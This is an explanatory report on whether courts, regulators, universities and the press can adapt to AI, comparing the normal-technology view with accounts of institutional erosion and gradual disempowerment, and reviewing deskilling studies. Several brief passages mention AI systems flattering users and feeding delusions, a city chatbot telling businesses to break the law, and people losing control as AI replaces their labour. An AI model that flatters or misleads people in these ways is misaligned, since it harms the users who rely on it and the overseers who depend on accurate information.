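# Does AI transform the institutions that are expected to adapt to it?

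## The argument and the terms it uses

Judges in the United States have to settle disputes about artificial intelligence, such as whether a company may train a chatbot on a newspaper's articles without paying for them. AI also seems to be changing how many lawsuits reach those judges. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) found that people without a lawyer, known as *pro se* litigants, appeared in 16.8% of federal civil cases in fiscal year 2025, excluding prisoners' cases. The long-run average is about 11%, and Shah and Levy find the rise hard to explain without generative AI.

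The courts' situation is one instance of a wider dispute about how societies cope with powerful technologies. Many people who are hopeful about AI point to electricity, cars and the internet. Each did damage, and each time courts, legislatures, regulators, markets and the press responded with new rules and habits, until most people could live with the technology and gain from it. All three are general-purpose technologies, used across most of the economy, and AI looks like another. The *adaptation argument* is that institutions will adapt to AI because they adapted to these earlier technologies. Critics object that AI changes the very institutions that must adapt to it, a property this report calls *reflexivity*. The strength of their objection depends on what an institution is and what adapting requires.

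### Institutions and their capacity to adapt

*How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2026) uses the word *institution* as sociologists and economists do, to mean a lasting set of rules, roles and shared expectations that governs a field of life, such as law, medicine or journalism. Hartzog and Silbey, both law professors, borrow the economist Douglass North's phrase "rules of the game". In everyday speech a court or a university is also an institution, but in the paper's terms a particular court, hospital or newspaper is an *organisation* within an institution, with its own staff and budget.

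An institution and the organisations within it can fare differently. A newspaper can close while journalism continues elsewhere. Journalism would also decay if every newspaper in a country stayed in business but their editors stopped checking facts and printing corrections. A count of the papers still publishing would not show this decay.

Hartzog and Silbey also describe what lets an institution change without falling apart. Its members share a purpose, so they can tell when an old practice no longer serves it. Roles within a hierarchy determine who may change a rule and who is responsible for the result. Expertise, which they locate in training and shared practice as much as in individuals, helps members tell good changes from bad ones. Autonomy protects their judgement from outside pressure. One of their examples is the March of Dimes, an American charity founded to cure polio. After the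 vaccine succeeded, the charity turned to birth defects, premature birth and infant mortality.

*Adaptation* is a change in rules, practices or organisations that reduces a technology's harms or secures its benefits. It covers more than regulation. Hammond's *AI and Leviathan: Part I* (2023), an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, imagines a world in which anybody can wear glasses that see through walls and clothing. People could give up on privacy and adopt new norms, they could put shielding in their buildings and underwear, or the state could ban or restrict the glasses and build an apparatus for inspecting everyone's eyewear. All three count as adaptation, though the last would create a very different state. An institution can also change without adapting, as when a court's backlog doubles.

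*Adaptive capacity* is an institution's ability to notice a problem, judge it, decide on a response and enforce it, though strictly it is people in organisations who do these things, under the institution's rules. For example, an insurer's software might start refusing claims that its policies cover. Somebody has to *notice* the problem, perhaps a reporter who collects enough patients' complaints to see a pattern. Somebody has to *judge* whether the refusals are mistakes, how much harm they do, and whether the software or the wording of the policies is at fault. Then a person or body with authority has to *decide* on a response, such as requiring a doctor to review every refusal. Finally, inspectors and courts have to *enforce* that rule against a company that doesn't want to pay for the doctors.

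A breakdown at any one step can stop the whole response. Different institutions also tend to handle different steps. Here, journalism does much of the noticing and medicine much of the judging. A fully functioning regulator may therefore do nothing because no reporter is left to find the pattern.

Capacity can also be low before any new technology arrives. Hartzog and Silbey admit that institutions "have been fragile and ineffective for some time". Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who are far more hopeful about adaptation, write in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that decades of accumulating veto points and procedure have made it harder for the American state to act. Only the weakness that AI causes counts as reflexivity, and this complicates the evidence on both sides, because an agency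 that responds slowly to AI may have responded slowly to everything for thirty years.

### The two arguments, step by step

The adaptation argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, cars and the internet, were powerful and did serious harm.
2. Institutions adapted to each of them.
3. They managed this because, while the technology spread, they kept enough capacity to notice problems, judge them, decide on responses and enforce them.
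4. Institutions will keep enough of that capacity while AI spreads.
5. So institutions will probably adapt to AI.

The argument is inductive, which is why it includes the word "probably". Its fourth premise connects the past to the future, and it is the easiest to leave unsaid because earlier technologies did not raise the question. In 1910, nobody had to ask whether the motor car would draft statutes or summarise evidence for judges. Careful writers do not present the whole argument as a forecast. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe their position, that people should treat AI like other general-purpose technologies, as "as much a prescription as a prediction".

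The reflexivity objection attacks the fourth premise:

1. Noticing, judging, deciding and enforcing all depend on skilled human work, on reliable information, and on some power over the people whose conduct has to change.
2. AI can alter each of these within the institutions that have to respond to it.
3. Some of the alterations lower adaptive capacity, and they arrive while institutions are still working out their response.
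4. So the record of earlier technologies does not by itself show that institutions will keep enough capacity while AI spreads.

This conclusion removes one support for the fourth premise of the adaptation argument but does not show that the premise is false. Most of the disagreement is about whether AI lowers adaptive capacity. It is easy to grant that AI can change how officials work and what they read, but evidence is needed to establish whether those changes do harm, how much, and how soon.

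The objection has no standard statement, and the version above combines claims from several writers who had other aims and different reasons. A reader can accept any one of the three claims below and reject the other two. Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI erodes expertise and deliberation. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over work that used to require people. Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that the forms AI is taking increasingly exceed the reach of "even the most rigorous legal and political regimes". This claim is about the limits of law, and it could hold even if AI did no damage to courts and parliaments.

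The objection is different from a complaint about speed, though Kulveit and colleagues also make that complaint when they warn that AI may develop and spread faster than regulators can adapt. A complaint about speed can treat adaptive capacity as fixed but too small, in which case more staff or a slower rollout would answer it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that *diffusion*, the spread of a technology into actual use along with the changes in habits and organisations this requires, takes a long time however fast the technology improves. But slow diffusion is less reassuring if AI reduces adaptive capacity as it spreads, because institutions would become less able to respond during the extra time they had.

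### Three routes into an institution

AI can automate an institution's own work. For example, a benefits office might replace its caseworkers with software and, some years later, have nobody left who can tell when the software is wrong. AI can also affect an institution by automating work that people outside it do. Drafting a complaint is part of a lawsuit, and the difficulty of doing so used to keep many people out of court. A chatbot makes drafting much easier, but it doesn't reduce the amount a judge has to read and may increase it.

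Second, AI can transform an institution by changing the information its senior officials receive. Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes senior officials who rely on a language model's reports about their juniors. The juniors can have internal documents written so that the model's reports flatter them. The senior officials then base their judgments and decisions on information that their juniors have shaped.

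The remaining route is *leverage*, the power to get concessions from others because they depend on something one can withhold. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a state funded by taxes on AI profits instead of on its citizens' labour, whose rulers then have little incentive to give those citizens a say. The routes will often overlap. The benefits office that dismissed its caseworkers also depends on its software supplier, and will find that company harder to regulate.

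AI's effect on institutions need not be bad. A chatbot that adds to a judge's workload may have written a complaint for someone with a sound claim and no money for a lawyer. Software that summarises letters could let a small inspectorate read all of its mail instead of a sample, and so notice a problem sooner. Farrell and Shalizi expect AI to "alleviate some problems, exacerbate others, and create new ones", as markets and bureaucracies did. Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson propose using AI to make bureaucracies more transparent, on condition that identifiable people remain accountable and can check that the systems work. Hartzog and Silbey doubt that these conditions would survive the pressure to save money and time. That prediction is about incentives and does not follow from reflexivity, since a reflexive technology could either raise or lower adaptive capacity.

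### How much the objection could prove

Suppose that the harmful effects do outweigh the helpful ones. It still matters which of three conclusions a critic means to draw.

The strongest claim a critic can make is that the history of electricity and cars gives no reason to expect institutions to adapt to AI. To establish this, the critic has to show that past adaptation depended on some condition that AI removes. Kulveit and colleagues come closest to showing this. They point out that even the most abhorrent regimes in history relied on people, which left those people some influence and caused the regimes to collapse eventually if they failed to meet basic human needs. If AI ends that reliance, adaptation to AI will lack a safeguard that was present in every past case.

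A weaker conclusion is that the analogy holds but provides less evidence than optimists suppose. A little arithmetic makes the difference plain. Let *h* be the probability that institutions keep enough adaptive capacity while AI spreads, *a* the probability that they adapt if they do keep it, and *b* the probability that they adapt if they do not. Then the probability that they adapt at all is

*P* = *h* × *a* + (1 − *h*) × *b*.

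If institutions kept their capacity in the earlier cases, as the adaptation argument says, then history is mainly evidence about *a*. For illustration, if *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.3, an optimist who takes *h* to be 1 gets a probability of 0.9, someone who takes *h* to be 0.7 gets 0.72, and someone who takes it to be 0.2 gets 0.42. All three agree about electricity and cars, and studying those cases further would not bring their estimates much closer together. They need evidence about what AI is doing to institutions now.

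The last conclusion is that institutions will adapt, but in ways that the past does not reveal. Farrell (2025) argues in *Understanding AI as a social technology* that major technological and social changes are inseparable, and that earlier technologies spread slowly because they required deep economic and social change and long political fights over who would benefit. On this reading, the optimist may be right that courts and legislatures will cope, but wrong to assume that they will do so in their present form. The inspectors of x-ray glasses would be such an adaptation, and some people would not welcome them.

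### Four positions and where they part

Narayanan and Kapoor's *normal-technology view* is that AI does its good and harm when people deploy it, which gives institutions many chances to intervene. They conclude that the sensible response is *resilience*, the policy of preparing to absorb and recover from harms that nobody can predict. Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI destroys civic institutions even when people use it as its designers intended, because it erodes expertise, cuts decision-making short and isolates people. Kulveit and colleagues defend the hypothesis of *gradual disempowerment*. They argue that institutions serve people largely because they depend on people's labour and thought, and will drift away from human interests as AI supplies both. Farrell and Shalizi class AI as a *social technology*, a systematic means of reorganising relations among people, and expect it to combine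 with older ones such as markets and bureaucracies in ways that nobody can yet predict.

These four positions rest on different views of whether earlier technologies left the institutions that governed them largely intact or remade them as well. One practical question is whether courts, whose supply of human judgement grows slowly if at all, can keep up once AI makes lawsuits cheap to write. Another is whether officials, and the people they deal with, can still find and correct a mistake after government software has made the decision. The press and the public notice many of a society's problems, and the four positions give different reasons to expect them to keep doing so when AI produces or filters more of what they read. If AI shifts leverage towards the companies that build it, legislators may have to regulate firms that they, their voters and their budgets have come to depend on.

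## The case that institutions will adapt as they did before

The adaptation argument holds only if institutions keep their capacity while AI spreads. Kapoor and Narayanan's April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* gives the fullest case that they will. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool, and that people can keep control of it without a scientific breakthrough or drastic new powers for governments. A normal technology can still have major effects, and they count electricity and the internet as examples. Much of their confidence comes from their expectation that AI will take decades to spread.

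### Four stages and their speed limits

*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk, divides the spread of AI through society into four stages: capabilities, applications, early adoption and wider adaptation. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, illustrates most of these stages with legal research. One company trains a better language model, which is a new capability, and another uses it to build a research tool for lawyers. Somebody then has to persuade law firms to use the tool. Even after the first firms sign up, the profession may have to change how it trains juniors, bills clients and checks work.

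The limits on capabilities matter least to the argument, because Kapoor and Narayanan hold that AI's effects would arrive slowly even if nothing slowed progress in capabilities. The essay lists a few of these limits, such as the cost of hardware and researchers' habit of crowding around fashionable ideas, which left neural networks neglected for decades.

It is hard to turn a capability into a product that people can rely on. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving yielded better data, which improved the driving further. That loop took over two decades, because a car has to be reasonably safe before anyone lets it collect more data on public roads. Skipping steps is risky, as an example from medicine shows. The health-records company Epic had a tool for predicting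 sepsis that did well in internal tests, but one of the clues it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of the cases. *Lab vs. Life*, an outside reading of the essay, mentions that an AI that became superhuman at coding might get around the loop by acquiring general skills that let it advance in other fields with little feedback from them.

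Early adoption depends on people's habits. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the companion piece of September 2025, adds that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on a given day. But use of these models rose dramatically when GPT-5 began to pick the model automatically, so a change in the product overcame what had looked like a limit on how fast people learn.

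The last stage often needs many people to act together, because it involves the structure of firms, social norms and the law. It is slowest where mistakes do the most harm. Kapoor and Narayanan helped compile a list of about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, including tools that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or a parent will mistreat a child. Most used decades-old statistical methods. Kapoor and Narayanan see safety as a major reason. Testers find it harder to anticipate how a complex model will behave in use, and regulators often enforce caution, as the American Food and Drug Administration does with medical devices.

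### How electricity reached the factory floor

The essay's model case is the electric factory. Before electricity, factories commonly ran on one large steam engine. Newport's *On the Dynamo and Email*, following the economic historian Paul David, describes how this engine turned overhead shafts, while belts and pulleys carried the power to machines packed closely around the shafts. When electric power became available, owners often just replaced the steam engine with a giant dynamo. Nobody had to shovel coal any more, but the shafts and belts stayed, and the new electrical parts were hard to keep running.

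Between 1880 and 1930, factories made what now seems an obvious change and put a small electric motor on each machine (Devine, 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). Electric motors supplied under 5% of factories' mechanical power in 1899 and took roughly two more decades to reach half. The change saved energy, but Devine puts more weight on the extra output industry got from the same capital and labour.

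The gain from electrifying factories didn't show up in productivity statistics until nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, Kapoor and Narayanan report, citing David's work. Owners first had to rebuild factories around the production line instead of the drive shaft, and change how they organised work and controlled the process. Workers in the new plants had more autonomy, so owners also had to hire and train differently. Industries worked this out by experiment, without a plan.

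The case is good evidence that a powerful technology can be on sale for decades before it has much effect. It is weaker evidence about government, because the people who reorganised the factories owned them and stood to profit. A legislature that has to restrain a profitable technology has a different problem, and the political history of electric utilities and cars is a better guide to it.

### Control at the point of use

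Kapoor and Narayanan base their claim about control on where harm arises. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates their thesis as a long causal chain from a new capability to its effects on society, with benefit and harm arising at deployment. For instance, a diagnostic model reaches a patient only through a software vendor, a hospital's purchasing office, a regulator of medical devices and a doctor whom the patient can sue. Any of them can refuse the model or change how it is used, and an AI that redesigned itself would still have no licence to prescribe. According to the guide, many of the limits on AI's power therefore do and should lie outside AI systems.

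This is why the essay separates capability from *power*, which it defines as the ability to change one's environment. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that capabilities may grow indefinitely. They think people can still decide how much power to hand over, because organisations test a system on small matters before they trust it with large ones. People would have less control over that decision if AI could talk them out of it, but Kapoor and Narayanan predict that AI will not be better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

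Kapoor and Narayanan give self-driving cars as one example of such control. They describe several federal and local regulators who set standards, gathered evidence and kept the power to revoke a company's licence. Waymo, which expanded cautiously, now leads on safety. Cruise moved faster, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber sold its self-driving unit after a poor safety record. They treat the correlation between safety and commercial success as causal, though the sample is only four companies.

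The same essay contrasts cars with social media, where competition from TikTok pushed other companies to fill their feeds with more recommended content and regulators were slow to act. The essay attributes the difference partly to how easily people can trace a harm to its cause. A car crash has an identifiable time, place and manufacturer, whereas researchers still dispute how recommendation algorithms affect users. In the terms used earlier, adaptation to social media stalled at noticing and judging, before anyone had much to decide or enforce. Kapoor and Narayanan expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media.

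They say that neither a breakthrough nor a disappointing new model should change how much anyone believes their view, because the controls lie outside the technology. They need this defence because some of their expectations of AI itself quickly became outdated. In the spring of 2025 they thought that AI had only a modest effect on real software engineering, and that the newest model could not work independently where errors had serious consequences. As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The guide also described the field as "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research.

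None of this shows that hospitals or courts have lost control of AI. But the thesis depends somewhat more on AI's capabilities than it first seems to. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* acknowledges in a footnote that the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

### Resilience as a policy

If the effects of AI depend on how people use it, nobody can list them in advance. The guide notes that AI companions and the delusions some users developed with flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections by AI had not happened. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore distrust policies that depend on forecasts.

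Kapoor and Narayanan borrow from Marchant and Stevens a list of four ways to govern a new technology: analysing its risks beforehand, restricting it as a precaution, holding people liable for the harm it does, and building society's ability to deal with harm, whatever form it takes. They argue that the risks of AI are too hard to identify before deployment for the first two to work well, and that uncertainty about who caused a harm weakens liability. They favour the fourth, resilience, and would start now by setting up early-warning systems, protecting whistleblowers and hiring technical experts into government. They would also decentralise control by having several regulators instead of one and making powerful models widely available to defenders.

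The rival policy is *nonproliferation*, which keeps powerful AI in few hands. They think it can't last, because the knowledge is already widespread, and that it would leave everyone exposed to any flaw in the few models that remained. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue from the history of cybersecurity. When worms began to spread across the internet, attackers had the advantage for a while, and fifteen-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. Defenders recovered through better browsers, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws. They also had automated tools that found flaws far better than unaided humans could, and attackers could download those tools for free too.

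Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow diffusion offers no protection here, since an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They also admit that resilience requires a lot from government, which has to pass laws, find money, coordinate agencies and warn the people at risk. They call the American record on this "underwhelming". They had yet to see concrete federal action even where their camp and its opponents agree, such as on transparency and auditing. They suspect that this weakness makes emergency powers look attractive, because a president can use those powers on a few AI companies without first repairing the ordinary policymaking process.

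So the policy depends on the capacity that is in dispute. The 2025 essay comes close to acknowledging this when it calls for protecting "the foundations of democracy, especially those weakened by AI", such as the free press. As a remedy, it proposes taxing AI companies to fund journalism and the arts, which would require a government strong enough to collect the taxes.

Kapoor and Narayanan can fairly answer that their view is partly a prescription. They want governments to do these things and do not promise that governments will. This answers the charge of complacency, but it also limits how much their view supports the argument that institutions will adapt, because good advice makes successful adaptation more likely only to the extent that somebody follows it.

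### Slow institutions and arms races

Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that some institutions barely change. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* cites American air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although the need to modernise it has become obvious. They use the example to show why AI will spread slowly, but a slow institution delays AI only where its adoption depends on that institution. The example also weakens their case that institutions will adapt, because an agency that cannot replace its own equipment in fifty years may be no quicker to write rules for somebody else's.

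Their other large concession is about fields where people compete. The guide expects much of AI's productivity gain in law and scientific research to go into arms races that leave society no better off. If both sides in a lawsuit can produce documents at a tenth of the cost, each has a reason to produce more of them.

Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) extend this argument to law in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*. They argue that advanced AI will not by default help people get the legal results they want for less money. Some of the obstacles are rules, such as those against practising law without a licence, which may prevent AI from helping the people who need it. A summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center lists the others as adversarial dynamics and errors in human oversight. The paper concludes that the legal profession's response will determine whether AI improves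 access or only makes legal documents cheaper to produce.

That conclusion is typical of the normal-technology view, since it leaves the outcome to an institution's choices. But it is not very reassuring, because the obstacles in the paper are external limits of exactly the kind the thesis relies on. Some of them block the benefits of AI while doing little to stop the flood of documents.

### Where reflexivity strikes

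The weak point is the inference that a limit outside AI systems is also beyond AI's reach. A limit is outside a system if the system can't remove it by improving its own design. Kapoor and Narayanan use such limits to argue that recursive self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence. That may be enough to support their conclusion, but it doesn't show that the limits will stay the same as people use AI around them.

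Some outside limits would remain, such as the time patients' bodies take to respond in a drug trial, which a regulator's software can't shorten. But most of the limits in the causal chain depend on what people in institutions do. A device regulator might come to rely on a language model to summarise manufacturers' evidence, and after some years have few staff who could read the originals critically. Manufacturers might use the same model to submit ten times as much evidence. In either case, the regulator would still review products with the same legal powers, but it would stop fewer bad ones than before.

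Kapoor and Narayanan could best reply that AI enters institutions by the same slow process as it enters everything else. The device regulator has to buy the summarising tool, test it, train staff and perhaps change its procedures. This takes years, and at every step somebody can object, demand an audit or insist on keeping enough experts to check the results. Governments also tend to be cautious about adopting AI. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley's complaint that American agencies have a "procedure fetish", and they worry that officials' caution about AI will push basic public functions out to less accountable private firms. When New York City moved too fast and released a chatbot that told businesses to break the law, the press noticed. On this view, reflexivity is another deployment problem that people can deal with as they deal with the others.

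## The case that AI erodes institutions from within

Kapoor and Narayanan treat damage to institutions as a deployment failure that people can catch. Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI wears down courts and universities when people use it "according to its design", and they deny that it is a neutral tool that the wrong people might turn against these institutions. If they are right, each ordinary, successful use of AI slightly reduces a hospital's or court's power to refuse or correct it. The checks that Kapoor and Narayanan rely on would then weaken without any apparent failure.

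### How institutions change

Suppose a university department's marking scheme rewards the wrong things. A lecturer who has marked essays for twenty years sees the problem. She argues about it with colleagues, some of whom think the scheme is fine, and takes the problem to a committee with the authority to rewrite the scheme. The committee rewrites it, and students and staff follow the new version because they trust the department's judgment.

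Hartzog and Silbey think adaptation needs purpose, expertise and hierarchy. This small episode contains two further conditions, open disagreement and legitimacy. An institution keeps its legitimacy only while people inside and outside it believe in its mission and competence. That belief grows out of everyday dealings, so an institution can lose it.

Hartzog and Silbey then ask what AI does to each of these. They borrow the term *affordances* from the study of technology, where it means the properties of an object that suggest how people can or should use it. The design of a coffee mug, for example, suggests lifting it to the mouth. In their view, AI's affordances encourage people to defer to it, hand over their tasks and manage without one another.

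### Expertise

The damage to expertise starts when software looks accurate enough to replace human judgement. Managers who are short of money then use it to replace staff. The remaining staff practise less and lose some of their skill. Employees also stop passing the job on to newcomers, who would have adapted it to changed circumstances. Meanwhile, the software relies on past data. Hartzog and Silbey cite Narayanan and Kapoor's own book, *AI Snake Oil*, to argue that predictive AI makes good predictions only "if nothing else changes".

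They conclude that AI harms an institution whether it is right or wrong. If it is right, people grow less skilled and their employers value them less. If it is wrong, somebody has to spend time fixing the mistake, or it spreads.

University students hand over to AI the tasks they would have learned from. Fewer of them become experts who can tell good work from bad, and peer review depends on such experts. Researchers also drift towards questions that suit AI, which tend to be ones with numerical answers. The university becomes less able to adapt because it gets worse at noticing and judging problems.

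Hartzog and Silbey add that AI rarely produces truly original ideas. That premise is harder to defend now that AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics. But the rest of their argument doesn't depend on it, because a university that got its best ideas from software would still need people who could decide which ones to pursue and teach.

### Decisions

Next, they argue that AI short-circuits decisions by cutting out the moments when people reflect on a rule or contest it. Their example is a judge who gives a defendant a much longer sentence for fraud than the prosecutor recommended. She explains that her AI system balances deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and incapacitation in an "unknowable but reliable manner".

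When a sentence comes from software that gives no reasons, the defendant has no reasoning to dispute and the judges on appeal have none to examine. Nobody can tell whether the next defendant in the same position would get the same sentence. Phrases such as "takes responsibility" also call for a judgement about a particular person, which Hartzog and Silbey think no statistic can supply. Later, the court's ability to adapt suffers, because courts discover bad rules partly through continued argument about their results, and here the rule is hidden inside the software.

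In a subtler version of this point, credited in a footnote to the legal scholar Ari Waldman, AI moves human judgement instead of removing it. The choices are made earlier, by people who know about code instead of, say, healthcare. On this view, the institution loses the ability to judge and decide because outsiders have acquired it.

Obeying also has no consequences for software. Hartzog and Silbey cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who disobeyed orders by not reporting an apparent American missile launch that turned out to be a system error. They see the same courage in whistleblowers and employees who contradict their superiors, and doubt that an institution can correct itself without such people.

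### Isolation

Finally, AI takes the place of conversations between people. Chatbots tend to flatter their users, who get less practice dealing with people who disagree. Colleagues may also lose respect for each other. Hartzog and Silbey cite a study of "workslop", AI output that creates more work for the recipient. Of those who received it, 54% thought the sender less creative and 42% less trustworthy.

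Journalism shows why this would matter. Reporters have to tell people things they would prefer not to hear, which works only if readers grant them some authority. Hartzog and Silbey expect readers who are used to agreeable machine-written text to disregard reporters. The press could then report a scandal accurately without anybody acting on it. Isolation therefore damages the ability to make decisions together and to get people to accept them.

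Paul Horwitz, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, calls this probably the most indisputable of the three charges. But Hartzog and Silbey's evidence for it is mostly about how people feel, and a poor opinion of a colleague falls well short of showing that an institution can't act.

### Working but unable to change

Together, the three mechanisms would leave institutions operating under rules that have changed little since the software was trained on them. Courts would still hand down judgments, and universities would still award degrees. Hartzog and Silbey call such institutions "ossified" and expect them to lose their legitimacy and eventually collapse, which is why their title refers to destruction.

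The final step is the least secure, because rigid institutions can last a long time. American air traffic control has kept its mid-century equipment for decades without collapsing. But the objection to the adaptation argument doesn't depend on collapse. If AI made courts and regulators rigid just when they had to respond to it, they could survive and still fail to adapt.

### Doctors with the software switched off

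The claim about expertise is the easiest to test, because researchers can take the software away and see how people manage. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*) reports something close to this test at four clinics in Poland, where doctors examine the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics installed software that marks suspicious growths on the screen. A trial already under way switched it on or off according to the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations in the three months before the software arrived with those in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 at each clinic while doctors got used to it.

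Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%), and afterwards in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the association held after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged more than 27 years of experience.

With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. That was higher than their unaided rate at the time, but no higher than their unaided rate before the software was introduced. A clinic that began keeping records only after installation would have concluded that AI was helping. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some earlier trials overstated AI's benefit for this reason. This may be the study's most worrying result for an institution trying to notice its own decline.

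There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused the whole drop. Nobody assigned doctors at random to use AI or avoid it. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, says in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that this workload could have lowered detection. He also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may just have changed their habits. The clinics with the highest detection rates at the start saw the largest drops, a pattern that chance alone would tend to produce. The doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before.

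A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. The trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment, that final rate was no different from their starting rate. The six experienced doctors' rate stayed between 26.7% and 28.3% throughout.

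The two results can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using the software. Their trial could also have missed a loss, because it ran for more than three years, long enough for ordinary practice to offset it, and because three of the less experienced doctors did no more than 25 examinations each in the last phase. The experienced doctors got no benefit from the software, perhaps because they paid it little attention, and doctors who ignore a tool are unlikely to lose skill by having it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

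### Students and new lawyers

There are more experiments on students, and their results conflict. In one trial, roughly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without unrestricted access to the language model GPT-4. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that access raised their practice scores by 48% but lowered their later unaided exam scores by 17%. Strömberg and colleagues estimated a similar pattern after following 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises their finding that homework marks rose after students started using AI, while closed-book exam marks fell.

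Some of the harm appears too quickly to be a loss of skill. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Grace Liu and colleagues gave 354 people fraction problems. Some had an assistant that would supply the answer on request, until the researchers took it away. Nachez reports in *Helped by GPT-5, Then Left to Their Own Devices* that across three such trials, people who had trained with AI succeeded 57% of the time without it, compared with 73% for the others, and gave up almost twice as often. People don't forget fractions during a short experiment, so they had probably become less willing to persist, which fits Osmani's guess about the Polish doctors.

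Other trials found gains. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates write an essay on an unfamiliar topic, some with AI, and then tested everyone without it. The students who had been allowed to use AI scored higher, and part of the gain remained a week later. It lasted among students who used AI as a tutor but faded among those who had it write for them.

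The trial closest to Hartzog and Silbey's field also produced evidence against their argument. Nick Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz gave about a hundred senior law students at the University of Minnesota four tasks. According to the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, these were a memo combining unfamiliar legal materials, a closed-book test, an application of the law to new facts, and a revision of that work. Schwarcz explains in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that students who used AI early did better later, even without it. He attributes this to a better understanding of the legal framework, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*.

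The mechanism seems real, but it depends on how people use AI. They learn less when AI does the part of a task that would have taught them something, and can learn more when it explains things to them. None of these studies follows officials or practising lawyers through years of routine use, so they don't directly test the claim about institutions.

Beginners may be a larger worry than experts. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes experts who get worse from novices who never become good. It describes a trial in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic quizzed software developers on code the developers had just produced. Those who had used AI scored almost two letter grades lower, and the gap was widest on finding bugs. Cline (2026), in *Who learns to think like a lawyer*, adds that such a loss may be hard to see. In an earlier trial, the weakest law students gained most from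 GPT-4, so their work looked adequate, and a law partner who judges juniors by their memos would have no reason to intervene.

### Compared with what?

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, published a response to Hartzog and Silbey in January 2026. In his abstract, reprinted in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he asks, "relative to what?" He thinks that Hartzog and Silbey implicitly compare institutions that use AI with ideal ones, where journalism is always a watchdog and universities always pursue free inquiry, while real institutions fall well short of this. Someone who can't afford a lawyer, for example, has to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help. Perlman wants critics to examine particular uses of AI and ask when each would ease an institution's existing problems. He does not predict a happy outcome and regards forecasts of utopia as simplifications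 too.

This is a sound objection to the phrase "death sentence", which Hartzog and Silbey use to describe "current AI systems". It is weaker against the claim about ossification, because an institution that is already weak can still get weaker. The fair comparison is between a real court with AI and the same court without it. Hartzog and Silbey could accept that, since they say removing AI would not necessarily repair anything.

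Many of the benefits Perlman describes also go to people who use an institution, and may not improve its ability to change. A tenant with decent free advice is better off whether or not law firms are still training good lawyers. But helping users can sometimes help the institution change too. If more tenants with sound claims reach a judge, the judge may learn about a kind of abuse that nobody had been able to bring to court.

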